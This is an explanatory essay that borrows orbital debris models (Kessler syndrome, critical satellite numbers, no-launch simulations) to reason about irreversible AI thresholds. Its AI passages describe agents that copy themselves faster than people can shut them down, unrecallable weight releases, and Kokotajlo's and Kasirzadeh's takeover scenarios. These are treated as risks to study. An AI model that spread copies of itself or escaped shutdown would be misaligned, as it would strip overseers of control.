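# Forecasting irreversible AI thresholds with methods from orbital debris modelling

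## What does it mean to cross a threshold before harm is visible?

Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both that still circle the Earth. Most of the worry concerns low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the Earth. Objects there can collide at around 10 km per second, and at that speed a 0.6 kg fragment can break up a 750 kg satellite. Each breakup creates new fragments, some of them heavy enough to break up another satellite. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere eventually brings fragments down, within years at low altitudes and over centuries at high ones. In 1978 Donald Kessler pointed out that collisions could create fragments faster than drag removes them, setting off a chain reaction now called the Kessler syndrome.

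Fragments and dead satellites already in orbit can be enough to keep the number of objects in an altitude band growing for decades, even while working satellites there operate normally. The European Space Agency tests for this by simulating a stop to all launches. ESA (2026) ran this scenario 100 times over 200 years, starting from the objects in orbit at the beginning of 2025, and the number of objects larger than 10 cm still rose. The model lets old satellites and rocket stages keep exploding at a declining rate for 18 years and then stops the explosions, so any later growth has to come from collisions.

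Committed harm is the damage that will follow from what is in place now unless somebody intervenes, while observed harm is damage that has already happened and that someone has noticed. Low Earth orbit has a good deal of committed harm but, so far, not much observed harm. Explosions and other breakups without a collision are still the main source of fragments, according to ESA, and Lewis and Kessler's *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* puts the number of active satellites in the spring of 2025 at nearly 12,000.

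### Thresholds and points of no return

A threshold is a value of a measurable quantity beyond which a system behaves differently in kind, for example by growing instead of shrinking. For debris, the quantity is the number of intact objects (whole satellites or rocket stages, working or dead) at a given altitude. Lewis and Kessler used an updated form of a stability model that Kessler co-published in 2001, and found that the number of intact objects in March 2025 was above the threshold for fragment growth at every altitude from 400 km to 1,000 km.

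A point of no return is the moment after which no available action can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost, whether or not anyone has seen harm. It differs from a threshold, which depends only on the system, because it also depends on what people are able to do and willing to pay. ESA (2025) concluded that keeping the chain reaction from escalating now requires active debris removal, or sending up spacecraft to bring dead objects down. A band of orbits well above its threshold can still be recoverable if removal becomes cheap, but it may have passed its point of no return years ago if removal stays very expensive.

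"Threshold" can also mean a policy target. ESA publishes an "orbital sustainability threshold" and expects risk to reach four times that level if present behaviour continues. ESA derived the threshold from 2014 launch traffic and a 90% success rate in clearing dead satellites from orbit. It calls any such target a subjective choice and compares it to the 1.5 °C limit in the Paris Agreement. Exceeding this level is undesirable, but debris does not start to behave differently there.

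### Three kinds of threshold

Some thresholds mark the start of self-sustaining growth, which continues after outside supply stops because the process produces new members faster than it loses them. Debris that keeps multiplying after the last launch is an example. The AI counterpart involves agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent population is a set of active agents that can influence one another or add to their own number. If each agent started more than one new agent before somebody shut it down, the population would grow without further human help.

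A release that nobody can recall is different because nothing has to multiply. In 1985 the US Air Force destroyed the satellite P-78 at an altitude of 525 km, and all 285 catalogued fragments fell out of orbit within about 15 years. In January 2007 China destroyed its dead satellite Fengyun-1C at 860 km, creating more than 3,000 catalogued fragments, many of which will stay in orbit for decades or centuries. The two tests were similar, but the difference of about 335 km in altitude determined whether waiting would be enough to clear the debris.

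With AI, the obvious case is the publication of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run an open-weight model, and those copies remain even if the developer takes down the download page. The measurable quantity is the number of copies beyond the developer's reach, and the threshold may be as low as one. The model may well be harmless, but if it later turns out not to be, the developer can no longer withdraw those copies.

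The remaining kind of threshold is the loss of the ability to respond. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) introduces the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a collision would occur if satellites stopped manoeuvring to avoid one another. The estimate fell from 164 days in January 2018 to about 5.5 days in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days*. By 4 May 2026 it was 2.5 days. The calculation assumes that orbits are random, but those in real constellations are not, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

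Operators can temporarily lose control of satellites, for instance in a major solar storm. They once had 164 days to recover and now have 2.5. A fleet crosses the threshold when the clock drops below the time recovery takes, which can happen without any collision.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. A hospital or ministry that has let go of everyone who could do the work without AI cannot switch off its AI systems, even after finding a serious fault in them.

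These kinds can overlap. Fengyun-1C's fragments cannot be retrieved, and they also add to the collisions that produce more debris. An open-weight model that could run as a self-copying agent would have the same overlap, because its released weights could not be recalled and its copies could make more copies.

### Why self-sustaining growth is hard to see

The usual measure of self-sustaining growth is the reproduction number, R, which comes from the study of epidemics. It is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Cases multiply when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. A "case" can be an infected person, a running AI agent or a satellite breakup.

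In Lewis and Kessler's data on six collisions and impact tests, the median breakup produced 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. At that number, R passes 1 once each of those fragments has, on average, a better than 1 in 112 chance of destroying something before it falls out of orbit. An operator would not notice odds of just under 1% per fragment, spread over decades.

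Suppose a process starts with 10 cases. The table shows how it develops for R = 1.1 and R = 0.9. In the last column, R is still 0.9, but five new cases arrive from outside in every generation.

| Generation | R = 1.1 | R = 0.9 | R = 0.9, plus 5 from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 36.1 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 1.2 | 45.1 |

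The first two processes are very hard to tell apart in the first two generations, but by the tenth they average about 26 and 3.5 cases. Real counts scatter around the averages in the table. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent chance events), the process with R = 1.1 shrinks in its first generation about a third of the time and has a 14% chance of eventually dying out. The process with R = 0.9 grows in its first generation about 29% of the time. An observer who sees 10 cases become 9 and then 11 therefore learns almost nothing about which side of the threshold the process is on.

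More seriously, the last column shows that with a continual outside supply, a process that would otherwise die out can grow faster than a self-sustaining one for a long time. The self-sustaining process does not catch up until about the fifteenth generation. A rising count is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining growth when there is an outside supply, as in orbit, where launches and explosions still supply most of the new material. ESA simulates a halt in launches, which nobody expects to happen, because removing the outside supply directly tests whether the rest would grow without it.

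The detection lag is the time between the crossing of a threshold and someone recognising that it has been crossed. At R = 1.1, a process takes a little over seven generations to double. If one generation takes ten years, that means about 70 years of slow and ambiguous growth. If a generation takes an hour, the process doubles within a working day, and the lag may be short but still long enough for people to lose control.

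### The "point of no return" in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have described the same gap between commitment and visible harm, mostly without calculations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project, posted *The date of AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong in October 2020. Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people who try to forecast an AI takeover have the wrong date in mind. He wrote that the date that matters for planning is the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much, which could come years before any AI system holds political power.

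Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a highly capable system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rival developers are about to release their own. In another, weaker systems are earning so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. In all three, people lose the ability to respond before an AI system has seized anything.

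In a second essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo argued that faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, but that different capabilities might cause them, each after its own delay. He was responding to the many forecasters who expected faster growth to signal the arrival of transformative AI. A single system costing a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, whereas automating the economy takes systems that are cheaper than human workers. As a historical precedent, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

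Kokotajlo did not consider this argument conclusive and allowed that the point of no return might come after growth accelerates. The argument still shows that economic output is a poor measure of the danger, but it does not provide a better one.

The most useful objection to speaking of "the" point of no return came from a reader's comment on *The date of AI Takeover*, which argued that the point depends on what is available to stop the process. The reader's example was a 1 kg ball in free fall that a net might catch. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 49 units works only for the first five seconds, and one that can hold 98 works for the first ten. Nobody can use the point of no return to choose a net, because they have to specify the net before they can calculate the point. The reader also doubted that influence over something as complex as AI development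 disappears at one identifiable moment, and thought it more likely to go through many small losses. Kokotajlo answered that the post had always meant the point relative to a particular "we", and the post had indeed mentioned gradual loss. Even so, anyone who claims that a point of no return has passed should say which actions they have in mind and what those actions would require.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, an abrupt and very large event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance and economic upheaval, weaken society's resilience until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this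 to a frog in slowly heating water. Grey and Segerie have since used the distinction in teaching material to sort the risks that arise as AI spreads through social systems.

Kokotajlo's point applies to both routes, since a decisive takeover can also become unstoppable well before it happens. The accumulative route resembles debris more closely, because small additions build up while the system looks much the same, and people then blame the final shock for a weakness that was already there. Kasirzadeh compares the "critical thresholds" in this process to climate tipping points. She lists what should inform these thresholds, including historical precedent, expert consensus and regular monitoring, but leaves their values to other work and does not settle on a quantity to measure. Debris modellers use the number of intact objects at each altitude, and they can calculate a limit for it.

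## How is the critical number of satellites calculated?

Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978), in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, studied how often satellites would collide and when the resulting debris would become significant. This was a simpler problem than calculating a critical number of satellites, which nobody had yet done. They noted a parallel with theories about the asteroid belt, where collisions grind large bodies into many small ones.

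Their model was crude by later standards. It used a random sample of 125 objects to represent a catalogue of 3,866, according to *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), and the average collision cross-section was 4 m². This gave 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year, or about one every 77 years. The more important result was how fast that rate would rise. Because a collision involves two objects, doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of collisions, whereas doubling the number of rocket stages only doubles the number of explosions, which involve one object each. If the catalogue kept growing at its usual pace, collisions would become an important source of debris around 2000.

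Kessler (2009) pointed out in *The Kessler Syndrome* that the 1978 paper did not claim that orbit had passed any critical threshold. Kessler (1991) later calculated a critical density of objects in *Collisional Cascading* and concluded that much of the population above 900 km was already past it. In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001) judged that the early estimates relied on incomplete data, and that some assumptions made the results too high while others made them too low. They replaced those estimates with a stability model, which Lewis and Kessler updated in 2025 in a paper with the same main title.

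### The stability model

N is the number of intact objects above a chosen altitude. The model leaves out lower objects because drag carries fragments downwards and a breakup at 700 km hardly affects satellites at 800 km. It also leaves out fragments too light to break up an intact object. F is the number of remaining fragments, and the model assumes that these fragments and the intact objects are spread evenly through a volume U.

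An object moving at speed V sweeps out a tube of space, and it hits whatever lies in the tube. Adding up the tubes gives the rate of breakups:

breakups per second = (N²σiV + NFσfV) / U

The first term covers collisions between two intact objects, and the second covers collisions between an intact object and a heavy fragment. The cross-sections σi and σf are the target areas for these two kinds of collision. N² counts every pair of intact objects twice, which is correct because each collision between them destroys both.

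Next comes removal. Drag takes energy out of a fragment's orbit, and the orbit shrinks at a rate s:

s = aρCv / M

Here a is the distance from the Earth's centre, ρ the density of the air, C the drag coefficient and v the orbital speed. M is the fragment's mass divided by its cross-sectional area. A compact lump of metal has a higher M than a piece of foil, so it sinks more slowly.

A fragment takes a time d/s to sink through a layer of thickness d, and that layer has a volume of 4πa²d. Multiply the fragment's density in the layer by the time it spends there and the thickness cancels, leaving 1/(4πa²s). If one breakup makes n heavy fragments, its total contribution at this altitude is

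E = nWM / (4πa³ρCv)

where W is a small correction for orbits that are not quite circular. When breakups happen at a steady rate, the average density of fragments is that rate multiplied by E. The model then assumes that fragments have this same density throughout the volume, which gives F = (N²σi + NFσf)VE. Solving for F gives the equilibrium:

F = N²σiVE / (1 − NσfVE)

The quantity NσfVE in the denominator is the reproduction number R, the average number of further breakups that the heavy fragments from one breakup will cause. The numerator is the supply of fragments from collisions between intact objects, which would exist even if no fragment ever hit anything. So the equilibrium is an outside supply divided by 1 − R. The process in the previous section's table with R = 0.9 and five outside cases per generation follows the same rule and levels off at 5/0.1 = 50.

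As R approaches 1 the denominator approaches zero and the equilibrium goes to infinity. Setting R = 1 gives the runaway threshold, the number of intact objects above which the fragment population has no finite equilibrium:

N(runaway) = 4πa³ρCv / (nWMVσf)

There is also a lower critical number, the unstable threshold. Above it, the equilibrium is finite but higher than the present fragment population, so fragments accumulate until they reach it. Suppose there are now k intact objects for every heavy fragment. Putting F = N/k into the equilibrium equation gives

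N(unstable) = N(runaway) × σf / (σf + kσi)

The unstable threshold depends, through k, on how many fragments are in orbit today, but the runaway threshold does not. R equals 1 only at the runaway threshold. A band of orbits can be well above the unstable threshold while R is still far below 1, and the growth then comes from collisions between intact objects.

In equation 10 of the 2025 paper, the denominator has σi instead of σf. This looks like a misprint, because σf appears in the 2001 paper, in the 2025 paper's own final formula, and in Wu's independent derivation in *A Framework for Space Safety Analysis* (2025). The difference matters to anyone repeating the derivation, because with the 2025 values, using σi lowers the runaway threshold by a factor of more than three.

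### A worked example at 800 km

The table lists the values for altitudes below 1,020 km. The cross-sections in the last column describe the objects in orbit in early 2025.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kessler and Anz-Meador | Lewis and Kessler |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | heavy fragments per breakup | 90 | 112 |
| M | fragment mass-to-area ratio | 125 kg/m² | 102 kg/m² |
| σf | cross-section, intact object and fragment | 14 m² | 18 m² |
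| σi | cross-section, two intact objects | 53 m² | 60 m² |
| k | intact objects per heavy fragment | 2 | 2 |
| W | orbit-shape correction | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | drag coefficient | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| V | average collision speed | 7.5 km/s | 7.5 km/s |

At 800 km, the orbital radius a is about 7,178 km and the orbital speed v is about 7.45 km/s. At an illustrative air density of 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³, a typical heavy fragment sinks by only about 360 metres a year. With the 2025 values, the numerator of the runaway formula is about 7.6 × 10¹¹ and the denominator is about 1.7 × 10⁹, so the runaway threshold is about 450 intact objects between 800 and 1,020 km. The unstable threshold is 18/(18 + 2 × 60), or 13%, of that, or about 59 objects.

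The density is reasonable. The US Standard Atmosphere of 1976, a reference table for average conditions, gives about 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³ at 800 km, which would raise the two thresholds to about 510 and 67. The 2001 results imply a similar density, 0.7 to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³, because in 1999 the population crossed the runaway threshold near 800 km, where the count of intact objects up to 1,020 km was between 400 and 1,000. But the sun heats the upper atmosphere, so the density at this height changes severalfold over the eleven-year solar cycle, and the thresholds change in proportion. Both papers assume average solar activity.

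With the illustrative density, the equilibrium equation gives these fragment populations:

| Intact objects | R | Heavy fragments at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 225 | 0.5 | 750 |
| 404 | 0.9 | 12,000 |
| 445 | 0.99 | 147,000 |
| 450 or more | 1 or more | no equilibrium |

Most of the deterioration happens in the last tenth of the way to the runaway threshold. Increasing the number of satellites from 404 to 445, which an operator might do with one or two launches, multiplies the eventual number of heavy fragments by about twelve.

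"Eventual" can mean a very long time, though. Kessler and Anz-Meador also ran a small numerical version of the model for the band between 900 and 1,000 km, starting with 400 intact objects and 200 heavy fragments. Even in this runaway case, the number of fragments took about a century to double. In a milder case without rocket stages, the number levelled off at about twice its starting value after a few thousand years.

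Kessler and colleagues concluded that, contrary to the popular picture of a cascade, one explosion or anti-satellite test cannot trigger an instability. This is because the number of intact objects determines the level the fragment population eventually reaches, and a breakup only makes it reach that level sooner. They also noted that the population could never become infinite in practice, since someone would have to keep replacing the destroyed satellites forever. They treat the runaway threshold as a practical limit on how many objects an orbit can hold without a growing debris problem.

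### Counting the heavy fragments

The drag coefficient and the orbital speed are easy to determine, but the number of heavy fragments per breakup is harder because measuring it requires breaking up a satellite and weighing the pieces.

Ground tests have shown that a collision breaks up the whole target when it delivers at least 40 joules per gram of target mass. At 10 km/s, this requires a projectile with at least 1/1,250 of the target's mass, or 0.68 kg for the 850 kg satellite P-78.

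Radar cannot measure a fragment's mass directly, so Kessler and Anz-Meador calculated it from the fragment's area, given by the strength of the radar echo, and its ratio of area to mass, given by the rate at which its orbit decayed. P-78 was ideal for this because it broke up high enough for radars to catalogue the pieces and low enough for nearly all of them to fall from orbit while under observation. The calculated masses of 202 fragments added up to 1,179 kg, more than the mass of the satellite itself, so they divided every mass by 1.5. That left 68 fragments above the limit. Some small, dense fragments were probably missing from the catalogue, and extrapolating from the larger pieces suggested a true number of 80 to 95. A laboratory test, in which a 150 g aluminium ball was fired into a 35 kg Transit navigation satellite, gave 90 to 100, and Kessler and Anz-Meador settled on 90.

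By 2025, Lewis and Kessler had much more data. They used the Fengyun-1C test and the accidental collision in February 2009 between the working satellite Iridium-33 and the dead Cosmos-2251. They also used DebriSat, a 56 kg model of a modern satellite that American researchers built for an impact test. A 570 g projectile hit it at 6.8 km/s and broke it into more than 200,000 pieces larger than 2 mm.

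Lewis and Kessler could not wait for all the orbital fragments to fall. For each one, they guessed an area-to-mass ratio, simulated the orbit, compared the simulated lifetime with the one in ESA's database, and adjusted the guess until the two agreed. This gave masses for 5,956 fragments, 96% of those in the catalogue. The counts of fragments heavy enough to break up a satellite of the same mass were:

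| Satellite | Mass | Mass limit | Heavy fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-78 | 850 kg | 0.68 kg | 86 |
| Fengyun-1C | 750 kg | 0.6 kg | 142 |
| Iridium-33 | 700 kg | 0.56 kg | 25 |
| Cosmos-2251 | 900 kg | 0.72 kg | 112 |
| DebriSat | 56 kg | 0.045 kg | 145 |
| Transit | 35 kg | 0.028 kg | 95 |

Iridium-33's count is out of line with the others, and Lewis and Kessler suspect that part of the satellite was not involved in the collision. They therefore preferred the median, which they gave as 112, to the average of 101. But the median of these six counts is 103.5, and 112 is the median without Transit. Using 103.5 instead would raise both thresholds by about 8%.

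The fragment masses are a larger source of error. Radar had underestimated the size of many fragments of 10 cm or larger by up to a factor of two, and Lewis and Kessler corrected for this. Even after the correction, the fragments of Iridium-33 and Cosmos-2251 added up to only a little over half the mass of each satellite, so they multiplied the fragment masses by 1.8. The number of fragments above a given mass falls roughly as the mass to the power 0.8, so an error of a factor of 1.8 in the masses changes the count by a factor of about 1.6. This error is significant, but small compared with the growth in the number of satellites since 1999.

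Nobody has comparable data for rocket stages. Kessler and Anz-Meador looked at 15 stages that had exploded in orbit and found fewer heavy fragments (about 50 per breakup), which also fell much faster. If collisions produce similar fragments, a satellite contributes nearly ten times as much as a rocket stage to making an orbit unstable. But an explosion has far less energy than a collision at orbital speed, so this is a weak basis for leaving rocket stages out. A model rocket stage was hit in a 2014 laboratory test, but Lewis and Kessler still did not have the fragment data in 2025.

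### Which altitudes were above the thresholds

Both papers count the intact objects between each altitude and 1,020 km and compare the count with the two thresholds. They stop at 1,020 km because the next crowded band starts at about 1,350 km, and heavy fragments from there would take about 8,000 years to fall to 1,020 km.

| Population | Above the unstable threshold | Above the runaway threshold |
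|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | 600–1,000 km | 800–970 km |
| February 1999, without rocket stages | some altitudes | none |
| March 2025 | 420–1,000 km | 620–1,000 km, and at or above it from 520 to 620 km |
| March 2025, without rocket stages | 420–1,000 km | 620–1,000 km, and close to or above it from 520 to 600 km |

Kessler and Anz-Meador assessed the higher band separately in 1999. They estimated that the whole region from 1,000 to 1,500 km was above the unstable threshold, and that the part from 1,300 to 1,420 km was also above the runaway threshold. The 2025 paper does not update the estimates for that band.

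In 1999 the runaway result depended on how rocket stages break up, since leaving the stages out made it disappear. By 2025 it no longer depended on this, because the average satellite below 1,020 km had become larger than the average rocket stage, and satellites far outnumbered the stages.

The model's parameters explain very little of the change between the two years. The newer data have more heavy fragments per breakup, but those fragments also fall faster, so the two revisions almost cancel (112 × 102 is only 1.5% more than 90 × 125). Larger cross-sections lower the runaway threshold somewhat. At the same air density, the 2025 values put the runaway threshold about 23% below the 2001 figure and the unstable threshold about 14% below. Over the same period, the number of intact objects below 1,020 km rose from just over 1,000 to more than 12,000, and many of the new ones belong to a single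 operator. When Lewis and Kessler ran the 1999 catalogue through their updated model, the thresholds hardly changed.

Several assumptions in both papers make orbit look more stable than it is. Both papers leave out explosions, as well as fragments that could cripple a satellite without breaking it up. They also use the density of fragments at lower altitudes for the altitude where collisions happen, although the density there would always be somewhat higher. Other assumptions have the opposite effect. Treating rocket stages like satellites may exaggerate the number of heavy fragments. Holding the number of intact objects constant overstates the risk from dead objects, which nobody replaces after a collision, but understates the risk from a fleet that keeps growing.

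Wu objects to treating everything above an altitude as one layer, because constellations (fleets of satellites working together) occupy separate layers. With three layers between 200 and 700 km, the total capacity depends on how operators divide their satellites among the layers, so the critical number becomes a range. One number per altitude is therefore a simplification, though this does not obviously make the 2025 result too high or too low.

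The most pessimistic assumption in both papers is that no satellite ever gets out of the way.

### Satellites that can move

Most satellites in the newest constellations can manoeuvre to avoid collisions. Lewis and Kessler (2025) chose not to correct for this because the benefit was uncertain. Radars cannot track every object that could break up a satellite, and each manoeuvre makes later predictions of the satellite's position less accurate. Operators also accept a small risk each time they choose not to move a satellite, and these risks add up in a large fleet.

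Lewis made the correction a year later in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026). He writes that leaving it out had probably made the 2025 outlook too pessimistic, since steerable Starlink satellites made up a large part of the March 2025 catalogue. The correction should matter most between about 420 and 620 km, where Starlink dominates, and much less between 800 and 970 km, where the 1999 population was already above the runaway threshold. Lewis did not rerun the 2025 catalogue with the correction, so nobody has yet published how far the unstable and runaway bands would shrink.

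He tested constellations one at a time instead, each in an otherwise empty orbit. The new model includes satellites that are ascending, operating, descending or failed. A working satellite manoeuvres to avoid collisions, which cuts its collision rate to 1% of what it would otherwise be. Taken alone, this reduction would make the runaway threshold 100 times higher.

Dead satellites limit the benefit because they cannot dodge and they leave slowly. Suppose that a fraction η of satellites fail, that each works for a time t, and that a dead one sinks at a rate s. In a layer of thickness d, the number of dead satellites for each working one is then

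dead / working = ηd / (ts)

Take the paper's values of 1% failures, five working years and a 10 km layer, and an Amazon satellite with a mass of 490 kg and an area of 2.3 m². With the air density from the worked example, a dead one sinks about 180 metres a year at 800 km. The layer would then hold about 11 dead satellites for every 100 working ones. The 100 count as one satellite each year for collision purposes and the 11 count in full, so the dead ones pose nearly all of the danger. A recent Starlink satellite has much more area for its mass and sinks over ten times as fast, and there would be fewer than one dead for every 100 working. (The paper's printed formula divides the term for dead satellites by an extra 4πa², which gives it the wrong units. The densities that Lewis derives it from do not require that factor.)

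This is why fleet size alone does not decide the outcome. Eutelsat Next, with 528 planned satellites, exceeds its unstable threshold, while a Starlink phone service with 15,000 larger satellites stays below both of its thresholds. Lewis began with 14 constellations, comprising nearly 1.7 million satellites, and later added two whose applications gave less detail. Nine of the 16 exceed a critical size:

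| Constellation | Planned satellites | Threshold exceeded | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX data centres) | 1,000,000 | runaway | none |
| Guowang | 12,992 | runaway | none |
| E-Space | 453,963 | runaway | if its 10 kg satellites have no propulsion |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | runaway | if its satellites have at least twice the mass and area of its first one |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | runaway | assumes 300 satellites at 1,800 km |
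| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | runaway | if its satellites resemble Starlink's |
| Starlink Generation 3 | 100,000 | unstable | none |
| Eutelsat OneWeb | 637 | unstable | none |
| Eutelsat Next | 528 | unstable | none |

The total of nine depends less on the assumed satellite characteristics than the split into six runaway and three unstable does. Before Lewis changed any of these characteristics, seven of the original 14 constellations exceeded a threshold, but only Starmind and Guowang exceeded the runaway one. If Stampede used satellites like Amazon's, its thresholds at 700 km would be 4,845 for unstable and 40,272 for runaway, so a fleet of 20,000 would be unstable. With satellites like Starlink's, the runaway threshold drops to 16,824, which the same fleet would exceed. Telesat Lightspeed, by contrast, dropped off the list once Lewis assumed that its satellites would work for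 eight years instead of five, because longer-lived satellites need fewer replacements and leave fewer failed satellites in orbit.

Apart from these guesses about design, nearly every assumption in the 2026 version favours the operators. It assumes that each constellation shares its orbit with no old debris, rival fleets or spent stages from its own launches. It also assumes that nothing explodes, every avoidance manoeuvre succeeds, and at least 99% of satellites leave orbit as planned, a better record than most satellites achieve today. The model spreads each fleet over a whole spherical shell, although the tilt of real orbits confines the satellites to a smaller volume. The 1% collision rate looks especially optimistic for very small satellites, because a fragment of about 8 grams can break up a 10 kg satellite, and radar will miss many fragments of that size.

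A constellation that fails under these conditions therefore has a real problem, if the guess about its satellites is right. Passing is much weaker evidence that a constellation is safe. For example, OneWeb and Eutelsat Next are each unstable but below the runaway threshold when considered alone, yet together they exceed it with OneWeb's existing satellite design and five-year lifetimes.

The astronomer Samantha Lawler told 文 (2026), in *计划中的巨型卫星星座可能产生失控的空间碎片*, that the risk may be worse than Lewis found, because he treated each constellation separately. In the same article, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, was sceptical of such a simple model. He would rather rely on the more complex models at NASA and ESA, which account for the behaviour of individual satellites.

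## How would anyone know that a debris cascade has begun?

Confirmed collisions are so rare that counting them, the obvious method, gives little evidence of whether a cascade has begun. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) cites ESA figures of more than 650 breakups in orbit, of which only four were confirmed collisions between catalogued objects (those that tracking networks follow routinely, mostly larger than 10 cm). With only four events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period runs from about 1.1 to 10.2.

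Detecting a rise in the collision rate by counting collisions takes a long time. Suppose catastrophic collisions, which destroy both objects, happen once every seven years on average, and the rate then doubles. An analyst wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Over 56 years, the old rate would produce 8 collisions on average and the new rate 16. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so it is about 2.8 at the old rate and 4 at the new one. The alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 8 to keep false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 standard deviations below 16 to detect the doubling 80% of the time. Both come to about 12.6, so 56 years is just long enough under this normal approximation. An exact calculation, which accounts for collisions coming in whole numbers, gives about nine expected collisions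 at the old rate, or 63 years.

Eight more collisions would occur over the 56 years than at the old rate. The 2009 collision between Iridium-33 and Cosmos-2251 produced about 2,300 catalogued fragments. Eight like it would produce about 18,000, compared with about 20,000 objects in the entire catalogue in 2020.

Even a confirmed doubling of the collision rate would be weak evidence of a cascade. The rate grows with the square of the number of objects, so a 41% increase in objects is enough to double it, and launches alone could add that many. The case for a cascade therefore depends on models.

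### Stopping all launches in a simulation

The simple formula for the critical number treats the satellites at each altitude as a uniform gas, while an evolutionary simulation follows individual objects. The simulation starts from a list of everything in orbit, with each object's mass, cross-section and orbit, and updates it in small time steps. Drag lowers the orbits, and new launches join the list. When two objects pass through the same small region of space, the program calculates their chance of colliding and draws a random number to decide whether they do. After a collision, a breakup model generates fragments with plausible sizes and speeds, which also join the list.

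Each run simulates one possible future, and a single chance collision can change the rest of it. Modellers therefore repeat the run many times with new random numbers. ESA plots every run alongside the average because the usual error bands might misrepresent the spread of the results.

The central test is whether debris would keep growing if all launches stopped. J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA ran this test in a 200-year simulation, described in *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris* (2006). The number of objects larger than 10 cm stayed roughly level until about 2055, because fragments fell out of orbit about as fast as collisions made them, and then rose. Growth was fastest between 900 and 1,000 km, where the number of objects roughly tripled and the collision rate rose about tenfold, as would be expected if the collision rate grows with the square of the number of objects.

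In 2013 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), a forum of national space agencies, published a comparison of six agencies' models. The modellers assumed that launches would continue as before, but that nothing would explode and 90% of satellites and rocket stages would leave low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions. All six models still predicted that the number of objects in low Earth orbit would grow, by 30% on average over 200 years, with a catastrophic collision every five to nine years.

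ESA's no-launch run from the 2025 population also ends in growth, as do its runs from earlier populations going back to 2005. On this test, low Earth orbit was already committed to growth before China destroyed Fengyun-1C and well before the first large constellations.

ESA's other scenario continues present behaviour. It repeats the launches of 2017 to 2025, adds the known plans for constellations, and assumes that 70% of rocket stages are disposed of successfully, but that only 15% of satellites outside constellations are. Under these assumptions, collision rates rise exponentially. In September, ESA (2026) published revised projections that cover 100 years instead of 200. It described the growth in objects and collisions even over this shorter period as a "runaway effect".

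The IADC's 30% figure and ESA's exponential growth differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how operators will behave. The no-launch result is more robust because it depends much less on such assumptions, though it still depends on the breakup model and on forecasts of the atmosphere. Most of these programs use NASA's standard breakup model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent models would be.

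The no-launch test also cannot show whether a population has crossed the unstable threshold or the runaway threshold, because the simulated population grows for the first century or two in either case.

### A check with source-sink models

Source-sink models come between the simple formula and a full simulation. They keep running totals for each layer of altitude, much as an accountant would, and are cheap enough to run for thousands of simulated years. Pasiecznik, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamical Systems Analysis of the Effects of the Launch Rate Distribution*, used one called MOCAT-3, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It divides the region from 200 to 900 km into 20 shells and counts working satellites, dead satellites and debris in each. For working satellites the equation is

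dS/dt = λ − S/Δt − losses to collisions

where S is the number of working satellites, λ the number launched each year and Δt their working life of five years. At the end of that life 95% leave orbit and 5% become dead satellites. Similar equations for dead satellites and debris add what sinks in from the shell above and subtract what sinks out below. Setting all the rates of change to zero gives the equilibrium. If the equations have no positive real solution, the shell has no level at which it can settle, which is the counterpart of exceeding the runaway threshold.

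Pasiecznik and colleagues took the busiest year of the past decade for each shell as their starting launch rate. They let launches grow for 50 years, held them constant for another 800, and looked at what was in orbit at the end:

| Yearly growth in launches | Final launches per year | Working satellites | Debris | Equilibrium found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,965 | 9,820 | 1,402 | yes |
| 1% | 3,232 | 16,146 | 1,743 | yes |
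| 3% | 8,614 | 42,976 | 4,317 | no |
| 5% | 22,533 | 111,830 | 22,061 | no |
| 7% | 57,883 | 270,980 | 741,220 | no |

In the top row, 1,965 launches a year and five-year lives would give 9,825 satellites if there were no collisions, so collisions barely reduce the fleet. In the bottom row, they reduce it by about 6%.

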